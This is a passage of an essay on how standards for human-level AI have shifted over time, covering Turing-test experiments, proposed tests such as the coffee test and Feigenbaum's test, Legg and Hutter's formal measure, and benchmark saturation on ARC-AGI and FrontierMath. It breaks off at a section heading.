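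Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, got a similar result with a weaker intervention. The 529 participants saw news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms, and the wording made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to the models. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking below that of adults but above that of infants, animals and robots. These ratings give little support to the idea that the public refuses to see any thought in machines.

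Other experiments change what people believe about who controls a machine. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* told participants either that a robot could act on its own or that somebody in another room was controlling it. Participants attributed more human social traits, such as being friendly or rude, to the remote-controlled robot, the opposite of what the researchers expected. That may have been sensible, since a human was supposedly choosing what it did. Judgments of competence seem to work differently. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) found in nine studies that people consider AI systems more competent when they operate independently of human oversight. People may therefore give a machine less credit when they can see its builders' influence on it, as critics of Deep Blue did.

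In both experiments, participants were not told how a machine arrived at its results. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* includes ratings of how intelligent robots seemed, but the researchers varied the robots' behaviour, not what participants knew about its causes.

### From volunteers to experts

Most of the people in the earlier cases were experts, so experiments on the public may not explain their behaviour. Chen, Kim and colleagues excluded people with a background in computing or a good knowledge of AI, so their results don't cover the readers Minsky and Weizenbaum had in mind. An AI researcher may understand a program well enough that it no longer seems mysterious. The public also often disagrees with experts about which mental states AI has, as Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) note in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language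 models*.

The volunteers also had no earlier standard to abandon, whereas Hofstadter withdrew a view of chess he had published 17 years before. Santoro and Monin compared the answers of two groups, each of which had just read an article. A difference between the groups shows how the article affected the average rating that day. It can't show that anyone had changed a long-held view, or that the effect would last until the following week.

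Interviews can follow experts' reasoning more closely. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge of public interest in AI, and on an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the main disagreements it identifies is whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a "digital mind". The question divides people in the field, but the researchers designed the project to develop a theory of how people make sense of AI, not to test why a particular expert had changed their mind.

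Even a perfect experiment on experts' motives would not settle whether their criticisms were correct. Even if it showed that critics of machine chess had been protecting human uniqueness, their claim that Deep Blue could only play chess would still be true.

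## Tests proposed before 2010 to fix the bar for human-level AI

People who design tests for human-level AI publish a standard in advance, so anyone can check later whether a machine met it and whether somebody changed it. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) noted that memory and arithmetic had once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence, and that brute-force search had since largely taken over chess. They therefore looked for principles "sufficiently fundamental so as to be unlikely to alter over time".

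People who proposed tests for human-level AI had no agreed definition of intelligence to start from. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70, half of them from psychologists. Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", while the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. Most proposals left out a definition and instead described what a machine would have to do. Such a test still needs a procedure and a pass mark, and several of the best-known ones lack a clear pass mark.

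### What Turing proposed

Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" starts with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later versions are simpler, with a machine and a person both trying to convince the interrogator that they are human.

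The pass mark often given for the Turing test, fooling 30% of interrogators, comes from a forecast in Turing's 1950 paper. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the test. In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said only that the machine had to fool a considerable proportion of a jury who were not experts on machines. When Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, Turing answered at least a hundred years.

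Turing's sample questions were fairly demanding. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, sets a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would give it away.

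### The Loebner Prize and the false alarm of 2014

In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring a yearly contest based on Turing's game. He offered $100,000 and a gold medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person, and a smaller prize each year for the most humanlike entry. In the first contest, each program only had to discuss one topic. Joseph Weintraub won with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", and it fooled five of the ten judges. The choice of topic made it harder for judges to hold irrelevant replies against the program.

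Programs in the Loebner Prize contest did much worse once judges could ask about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing would have been disappointed by the progress made by the end of the twentieth century. Minsky thought so little of the contest that in 1995 he offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop it. It ended in 2019 with the main prize unclaimed.

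In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for poor English and limited knowledge. It convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33%, and the organisers used Turing's forecast as the pass mark. Newspapers around the world repeated the claim. *AI Evaluation* calls the over-reaction preposterous, because the results were not significantly better than those of earlier Loebner contests, or even of ELIZA.

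### The San Diego experiment

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a version of the test in which each judge talked to a single partner. With its best instructions, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of its games, while real people did so in only 66% of theirs.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes a later experiment by the same researchers that was harder for the machine. The 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator always had one person and one program side by side on a split screen. Interrogators who could not tell them apart would pick the program as the person about half the time, but they picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time.

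Some models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Other models' instructions gave only the goal of seeming human and some background about the experiment. The experiment included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were merely guessing. If they had been, ELIZA would also have won about half its rounds.

| Program | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
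|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

The last column comes from a later experiment with 205 people, which Jones and Bergen ran because five minutes might have been too short. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5. The interrogators exchanged almost three times as many messages and still could not pick out the person.

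GPT-4.5 with its persona clearly passed. Interrogators chose it as the human significantly more often than the real people it competed with, a higher standard than anyone seems to have proposed before. Without the persona, interrogators chose it 36% of the time overall and were right the other 64%, which would still have satisfied Turing's forecast. The undergraduates alone were right 72% of the time, narrowly too often to satisfy it.

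GPT-4.5's persona probably helped it, and a sceptic could call it the same trick that Eugene Goostman had used to lower judges' expectations. But Goostman convinced a third of its judges, whereas judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen point out that an odd style can be enough to lose such a contest, but to win, a program has to seem more human than the person it is up against.

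The interrogators' questions are a better reason for caution. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who typed nonsense or told the program to ignore its instructions were the most accurate, but few people tried either. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a real person. Bergen remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and he doubted that Turing had such traits in mind. Turing did imagine at least one of them, since his sample dialogue includes a wrong sum, but he also expected the interrogator to ask for a sonnet.

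Other trials in 2026 gave mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a leading model passed in Finland, partly because judges underestimated how well a model could reproduce Finnish culture. The paper therefore recommends treating the test as an experiment in cultural competence. Speech was harder to fake, and people who judged spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected 72,191 judgments of 37 AI systems across six tasks, including word association and estimating colours.

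### Was the shrug an example of moving the goalposts?

A machine had passed the Turing test, the best-known test in the field, but the response was muted compared with the excitement of 2014. Jones and Bergen's paper appeared in a leading journal in May 2026, and three weeks later *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) covered it for The Week under the label "Under the Radar". Timing partly explains the muted reaction, since Jones and Bergen had already released their results in early 2025, and by then hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT and knew how well it wrote.

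Many specialists had also rejected Turing's test long before any machine could pass it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French imagined islanders who had only ever seen one flying animal, the seagull. They decide that a thing flies if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail. French argued that Turing's test could likewise establish humanlike intelligence but would miss any other kind.

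French also thought that a skilled interrogator would always detect the machine. The interrogator could first ask a sample of people how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, then ask the same question in the test. People react to such words through associations built up over a lifetime, and French argued that a machine without that experience would give itself away. This prediction has held up less well than his seagull analogy, because models learn many human associations from text. But the interrogators in the San Diego experiment did not ask prepared questions of this kind, so the experiment did not refute him.

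In 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford called the Turing test harmful in the title of a conference paper. They wanted AI researchers to stop imitating people, much as engineers had learned to fly only after they stopped imitating birds. They also criticised the test's experimental design, because a machine passes when the judges find no difference between it and a person, and careless judges will miss differences that exist. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to address this problem.

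In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) noted that critics who thought the Turing test led AI in the wrong direction often wanted harder and broader tests. They complained that it focused too much on behaviour and language and too little on the physical world. People who made these complaints in 1990, 1995 or 2005 could repeat them in 2026 without changing their standards. Jones and Bergen had already written in 2023, when GPT-4 was still failing the test, that it had known limitations as a measure of intelligence.

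The goalposts have moved only if someone accepted a test and then rejected it because a machine had passed. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) comes close in its reasoning, concluding that the Turing test is not enough to identify AGI because language models already passed some versions of it. On its own, that argument would be an example of Tesler's theorem, which says that AI is whatever machines haven't done yet. The paper also makes a better argument, that such tests often show how easily people can be fooled, for which ELIZA had provided evidence since the 1960s. The paper also doesn't show that its authors ever accepted the test.

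In 2002, the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and wrote down the rules to protect themselves against disputes over what counts as passing. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must also rank as high for humanness as at least two of the people. These rules have been available for more than twenty years to anyone who wanted a stricter test than five minutes of small talk. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a commenter likewise objects to announcing a pass until AI has managed it under particular conditions. Such a demand is fair if the conditions are old, but suspicious if the critic has only just thought of them.

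The bar moves partly because the test relies on the judgment of interrogators, who learn. As people get used to how chatbots write, a program that passed in 2025 may fail in 2028 even if it hasn't changed.

### Tests that need a body

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test in 1989. To pass, a robot must be able to do everything that people do among objects and other people, so well that nobody can tell it from a person. It would have to keep this up for a lifetime, not just for five minutes or a day.

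Harnad's reason was Searle's Chinese room argument, which he agreed showed that a program cannot get meaning from symbols that connect only to other symbols. A robot that could pick out a hamburger, carry it to the table and notice that it was burnt would have connected the word "hamburger" to an actual object. Harnad conceded that a robot might pass the test and still have no mind, but said we have no better evidence that other people have minds.

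The main objection is that the test demands too much. A person paralysed since birth can think but could not do everything the robot must do. No robot is close to passing. Harnad also expected that a machine would need a robot's contact with the world even to keep up a lifelong typed correspondence. Today's models make that look doubtful, though a 15-minute chat is much shorter than the correspondence he had in mind.

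The coffee test requires a robot to enter an ordinary home it has never seen, find the coffee, the machine and a mug, and make a cup. People usually attribute the test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), Wozniak told *PC World* in July 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could do this. AGI researchers later turned his forecast into a standard for intelligence, which he had not proposed.

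Nobody specified how many homes the coffee test should cover, how long the robot would have or how many breakages were allowed. It is unclear why passing would show general intelligence, since a company might build a robot that could make coffee anywhere and do nothing else. Hofstadter made the same mistake when he treated success at chess as a sign of general intelligence. The best household robots at the time were machines such as Willow Garage's PR2. The Foresight Institute's *AI* expressed doubt that any of them came close to passing, and offered a guess that robots would be usable in another decade and skilful a decade after that.

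Robots have since managed parts of the task. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot putting a capsule into a coffee machine and pressing the button, after learning from ten hours of video. In 2025 robots from Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens they had not seen. Neither demonstration required a robot to make coffee in a series of strangers' homes, and no published trial seems to have done so.

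### Experts and employees

In 2003, Edward Feigenbaum proposed a test that uses expert questioning instead of small talk. The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine. In each field, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, or a similar body, competes against the computer. Another member from the same field acts as judge, questioning both without knowing which is which, and can pose problems or ask for explanations and theories. The computer passes if the judge in at least one field cannot reliably identify the human.

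Feigenbaum's test has one of the clearest pass marks of the period, although the word "reliably" implies more rounds than he specified. He deliberately left out common sense and everyday life, so a machine could pass without being able to follow a family argument. The test also shares a flaw with Turing's, because a machine that is much better than the Academy member has to hide it. An expert who gets a correct and detailed answer within a minute will know that it came from the computer.

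Nobody appears to have run Feigenbaum's test as he described it. AI's mathematical results of 2026 suggest that specialist knowledge would not be the obstacle, but solving problems does not show that a judge would be unable to tell the machine from a human expert.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, whose 1971 textbook had defined AI by tasks that normally require human intelligence, proposed an "employment test" that did not involve imitation. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the main passage. To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson's sample of jobs, taken from a government website, included paralegal, receptionist, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these, and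 he responded by asking what they thought human-level AI meant.

The fraction is useful because it can show partial success. At least eight of the 22 jobs in the sample are mainly manual, so a program without a body could not score much above 60%, however clever it was. Nilsson was less clear about the pass mark. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage from the same article in which he wrote that human-level AI would imply automating "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". He also called for systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs. These are three different standards, because a machine could do most of the tasks in every job without being able to do all the tasks in any of them.

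The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* also distinguishes tasks from jobs. In a job, an employee has to pursue a goal through ambiguous instructions and changing circumstances instead of completing a list of steps. The magazine cites research in which employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. This is evidence that AI affects hiring, but employers could be hiring fewer juniors because each remaining worker gets more done, not because a machine can do a whole job. AutomationBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, also measures performance on tasks. Whether machines can pass Nilsson's test is therefore still an open question, though they have made a lot of progress on the desk jobs.

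The bar in the employment test also moves, because the set of "jobs ordinarily performed by humans" changes as machines take jobs over. The Dartmouth proposal's "problems now reserved for humans" changed in the same way. Before 1950, for example, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations. If every occupation that machines mastered were removed from the list, the fraction of listed jobs they could do would never reach 100%. Scoring machines against the list of jobs from 2005 would solve this.

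In January 2026, after GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, Ng published a new "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge sets the candidate several days of work on a computer, such as training for a call centre and then taking calls, and the candidate must do as well as a skilled person. Ng was replacing a standard that a machine had already met, but his test is close to the half of Nilsson's test that covers desk work, so critics had been asking for something like it for twenty years.

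### The Lovelace Test

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had no pretensions to originate anything. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test. A machine passes if:

1. it produces some output, such as a story;
2. the output is not a fluke, because the machine can repeat the process that led to it;
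3. its designer, or somebody with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a common habit of deciding that a problem did not require intelligence if it can be solved in a way people understand. Turing and Minsky had noticed the same habit. The Lovelace Test turns it into a rule, since a machine can pass only while nobody understands how it works.

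The Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain, doesn't define "explain". The engineers who trained a language model can explain any poem it writes in general terms, because they know the network's structure and training procedure and could, with enough patience, repeat every multiplication. If that counts as an explanation, no computer can pass. If the designers have to say why the model produced a particular image or rhyme, nobody can do so fully, and today's models pass easily. So does a small neural network whose terrible poems are equally hard to account for. The test therefore can't distinguish originality from obscurity, and no experiment will settle whether a machine has passed until somebody specifies what an explanation has to contain.

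Ferrucci later led the IBM team behind Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Adams and colleagues wrote soon afterwards that Watson lacked the common sense of a five-year-old.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure intelligence with a number rather than a pass or fail. They imagine an agent, either a person or a program, that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. The environment could be a game of noughts and crosses or a whole city. The agent does not know the rules in advance and has to learn what earns rewards. The total reward in any environment is at most 1.

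The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so a simple environment has a small K. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as people do when they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated formula that also fits those numbers gives 58.

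Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, pressing the right-hand of two buttons always earns a reward. In the second, the agent must alternate between the buttons to earn it. The third is chess, with a reward for winning. A chess specialist wins every game but presses buttons at random, while a simple learner soon learns both button tasks but plays chess badly.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
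|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand button pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternate the buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.079. The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32 ≈ 0.138, so it counts as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue would score very low because it could do only one complicated thing.

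In the example, perfect chess added less than 0.001 to the specialist's score, even with a program length of ten bits, which is far too short for the rules of chess. If the shortest program had 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Nearly all of an agent's score depends on environments simpler than anything people care about, and the abilities that separate a scientist from someone who can competently press buttons would change the score only many decimal places down.

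Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that goes through the environments in order and produces the first one whose K is over a million. But that environment's K would then be small, because a short program produces it, which is a contradiction. Any program that produces an environment gives an upper limit for its K. To be sure that no shorter one exists, we would have to know what every shorter program does, including those that run forever, and no general method can identify those. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time.

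K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a single short instruction for "play chess", chess would be one of the simplest environments and Deep Blue would rate as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective, because a suitable choice of language can drastically change how machines rank.

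Legg and Hutter avoided the AI effect by not setting a bar for human-level intelligence. Even with a fixed language, their measure could not be used to tell when a machine had reached human level, because they did not know what a person would score.

### What is still open

Of these tests, machines have clearly passed only Turing's, in the standard form with lay judges and conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. They also met his forecast, about 25 years late, that the average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Kapor and Kurzweil's rules require two-hour interviews, so these results don't settle their bet, which has three years to run.

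Harnad's test, Nilsson's test and the coffee test remain unpassed because all three require hands, which has little to do with conversation or mathematics. Critics were already asking for this decades ago, so proposing one of these tests today does not change the standard. But someone who expected language and reasoning to be the hard part in 2005, and now treats plumbing as the true mark of intelligence, has changed their mind and ought to say so.

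Feigenbaum's test needs no hands and has a definite pass mark. Six willing scientists could settle it within a few weeks.

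## What moving the bar does to measures and forecasts of progress

Hardly anyone ever ran the tests of Harnad, Nilsson or Feigenbaum, so nobody has had to replace them. In recent years researchers have mostly measured AI with benchmarks, fixed sets of test items used to score and compare systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Researchers then have good reason to publish harder ones, and do, but someone who follows only the latest test will keep seeing machines get low scores.

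### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a benchmark that would measure something more lasting than skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" skill at any known task, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's team did, or by supplying unlimited practice. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

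intelligence ≈ skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from the practice. Suppose the shortest program that passes the test is 1,000 bits long, and it takes 200 bits of instructions to produce it from the shortest program that handles the practice examples. The difficulty is then 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the practice program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero and passing is no evidence of intelligence. Suppose also that two learners reach the same skill on the same task with the same prior knowledge, worth 2 units, but one needs 8 units of experience and the other needs 98. The first uses 10 units in all and the second uses 100, so the first scores ten times as high.

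Nobody can calculate these program lengths exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests.

Chollet also used the definition to answer McCorduck's complaint about AI's critics. A person can become good at chess only by learning it, but a program may have got its skill from engineers. He concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills.

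This supports people who stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence in machines. But it could also become an excuse for dismissing anything a machine does, since a critic can always suspect that the builders or the training data supplied the skill. Chollet guarded against that by publishing a test he thought would be hard to pass with skill from either source.

### A sample puzzle

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. It had 1,000 puzzles, each with about three worked examples and usually one problem to solve. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 squares, but a single row is enough to show the idea. The puzzle below uses a rule that Chollet illustrates in his paper. R is a red square, B is a blue one, and a dot is an empty one.

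| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | · B · · R · | · B R · · · |
| Example 3 | · R · B | · · R B |
| Problem | B · · · · · R | ? |

The red square moves towards the blue one until they touch, so the answer is B R · · · · ·. Someone who had seen only the first example might think that red always moves three squares to the right, but in the second example it moves left.

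The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas people acquire very early, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not write solutions in advance. Solvers had three attempts at each one and had to get every square right.

Chollet predicted that if a machine solved such puzzles as well as people do, it could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and said it might turn out as badly as the earlier hopes for chess, especially if somebody found a way to solve the puzzles without intelligence. He also had not shown that success at the puzzles predicted success at anything else.

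### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Progress was slow at first. The paper *ARC-AGI-2*, which introduced the second version, reports that a program searching for short programs won a 2020 contest by solving 20% of the private puzzles. By early 2024 language models had grown more than 10,000-fold, but the best score had risen only to about 34%. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reached about 80%.

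The second version, released in 2025, kept the same puzzle format. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, wanted the new puzzles to be harder to solve by brute-force search. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's contest scored 24%. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on it at launch.

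The table combines these scores with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Dashes mark versions that did not exist yet or scores that don't matter for the comparison.

| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | contest winner | 20% | – | – |
| early 2024 | best result | about 34% | – | – |
| late 2024 | o3 | about 80% | – | – |
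| 2025 | contest winner | – | 24% | – |
| spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.4% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 had 97.5% on version 1 and 7.8% on version 3. Someone who looked only at the first score could have concluded that machines had finished learning to reason, while someone who looked only at the second could have concluded that they had barely started. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% "scandalous", though also impressive in a way.

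Both people had accurate figures, but neither could see how fast AI was improving. The first would have noticed almost no change over the next four months, because scores on version 1 could rise by only 2.5 more points. The second didn't know about the years of progress before March, and would have been astonished in September, when GPT-6 scored nearly 100%.

Some of that jump came from letting the model keep its reasoning between moves, which the standard set-up does not allow. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record when it grew too long. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the standard set-up. The last two scores for version 3 in the table come from a set-up like OpenAI's. In the standard set-up,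 GPT-6 scored 62.7%, still eight times as much as GPT-5.6.

The difference between set-ups remains large. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scores 70.3% in the standard set-up and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. A person playing one of these games can remember the previous move, so the more generous set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people. The standard set-up is useful for comparing models with each other because it doesn't depend on each company's own software.

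Scores are also low at each launch because of how the tasks are chosen. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" as the principle for choosing them. Designers who follow it leave out whatever machines can already do, so every new version will begin with a large gap between human and AI scores, however much AI has improved. The gap shows that machines still have a weakness, but its initial size is a poor measure of how far they are from human ability in general.

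The same thing happened with FrontierMath, whose problems almost nobody finds easy. Epoch AI commissioned them from mathematicians and put the hardest in a set called Tier 4. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to a QbitAI report that month. Top scores rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months, so for most of that time Tier 4 was either too hard or too easy to distinguish many models.

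### Putting different tests on one scale

One remedy is to link the tests, as examination boards do when they compare candidates who sat different papers. Epoch publishes a Capabilities Index that gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty))),

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

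In an example with invented scores, a is 1 for both tests and the old test's difficulty is 0.

1. Model W scores 27% on the old test. The formula gives 27% when ability is 1 point below difficulty, so W's ability is −1.
2. Model X scores 88% on the old test, which corresponds to 2 points above the difficulty. Its ability is 2.
3. X also takes the new test and scores 27%. The new test must be 1 point above X's ability, so its difficulty is 3.
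4. Model Y takes only the new test and scores 88%. Its ability is 2 points above 3, or 5.

W and Y never took the same test, but X connects them. The formula can also fill in the missing scores.

| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | −1 | 27% | 2% (predicted) |
| X | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Y | 5 | 99% (predicted) | 88% |

On the common scale, X is 3 points better than W, and Y is 3 points better than X. Someone with only the old test would see gains of 61 and then 11 points, and think that progress had nearly stopped. Someone with only the new test would see gains of 25 and then 61 points, and think that progress had sped up.

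Epoch jointly estimates the abilities of many models and the difficulties and slopes of many benchmarks, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Replacing a saturated benchmark then doesn't disrupt the record of progress, provided some models get middling scores on both the old test and the new one. A score of 0% or 100% shows only that a model's ability is far below or above the benchmark's difficulty. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from one extreme to the other in six months, so relatively few models can link it to other benchmarks.

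The index also has a more basic limitation, because a single number for ability assumes that a model that does better on one test will tend to do better on the others. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on puzzles and 7.8% on games, a gap that a single number can hide. The formula also makes 3 points near the top of the scale equal to 3 points near the bottom, though they may not represent the same amount of improvement.

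### A fixed score for AGI

Another remedy is to choose a broad standard once and keep it fixed. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty colleagues, takes this approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and bases its list of abilities on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. The ten abilities, which include general knowledge, mathematics, vision and several kinds of memory, each count for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

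Because the parts have fixed weights, nobody can quietly drop one that machines have mastered. GPT-5 got the full 10% for mathematics, and later progress in mathematics can't change that score. It got nothing for storing new long-term memories, so anyone who asks for such memory in 2027 can point out that the list already included it.

However, the percentages don't measure how much of the work is done. GPT-5 scored 57%, but the last few parts could take much longer than the rest, or one invention could solve them all. The equal weights are also a choice, and someone who cares mainly about science would probably give reasoning more weight than speed. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by amnesia.

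Gary Marcus, one of the co-authors, later argued against Chen and colleagues' claim that AGI had arrived. Because he had already endorsed a detailed standard, it is easier to check whether he keeps to it.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

All these measures rest on the assumption that machines with higher scores are closer to general intelligence. Dreyfus mocked this assumption in 1965 by comparing it to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. The climber's figures may be accurate, and he is a few metres nearer the moon, but he is wrong to think that more climbing will get him there. Dreyfus later adopted Bar-Hillel's name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy, which is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal.

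Contest entries for ARC-AGI show why the objection still matters. Faisal reports that a tiny model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored almost 36% on the public leaderboard for version 2. That is impressive engineering, but the score doesn't mean the model is 36% of the way to doing what people can do. A general-purpose model with the same score is much better evidence of progress, because it can also write software and summarise contracts.

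A critic who compares AI research to climbing a tree needs to explain why the method must stop working. Dreyfus pointed to the limits of counting out, but he used them to explain why chess programs had stopped improving, when they were still improving. If progress continues past the limit a critic has identified, the critic needs a new explanation.

Dreyfus's point also applies to pessimistic forecasts, because a low score doesn't show that the goal is far away any more than a high score shows that it is close. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored less than 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Extrapolating from the scores up to then would have put success many years away, but it came that September.

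### When is a new standard legitimate?

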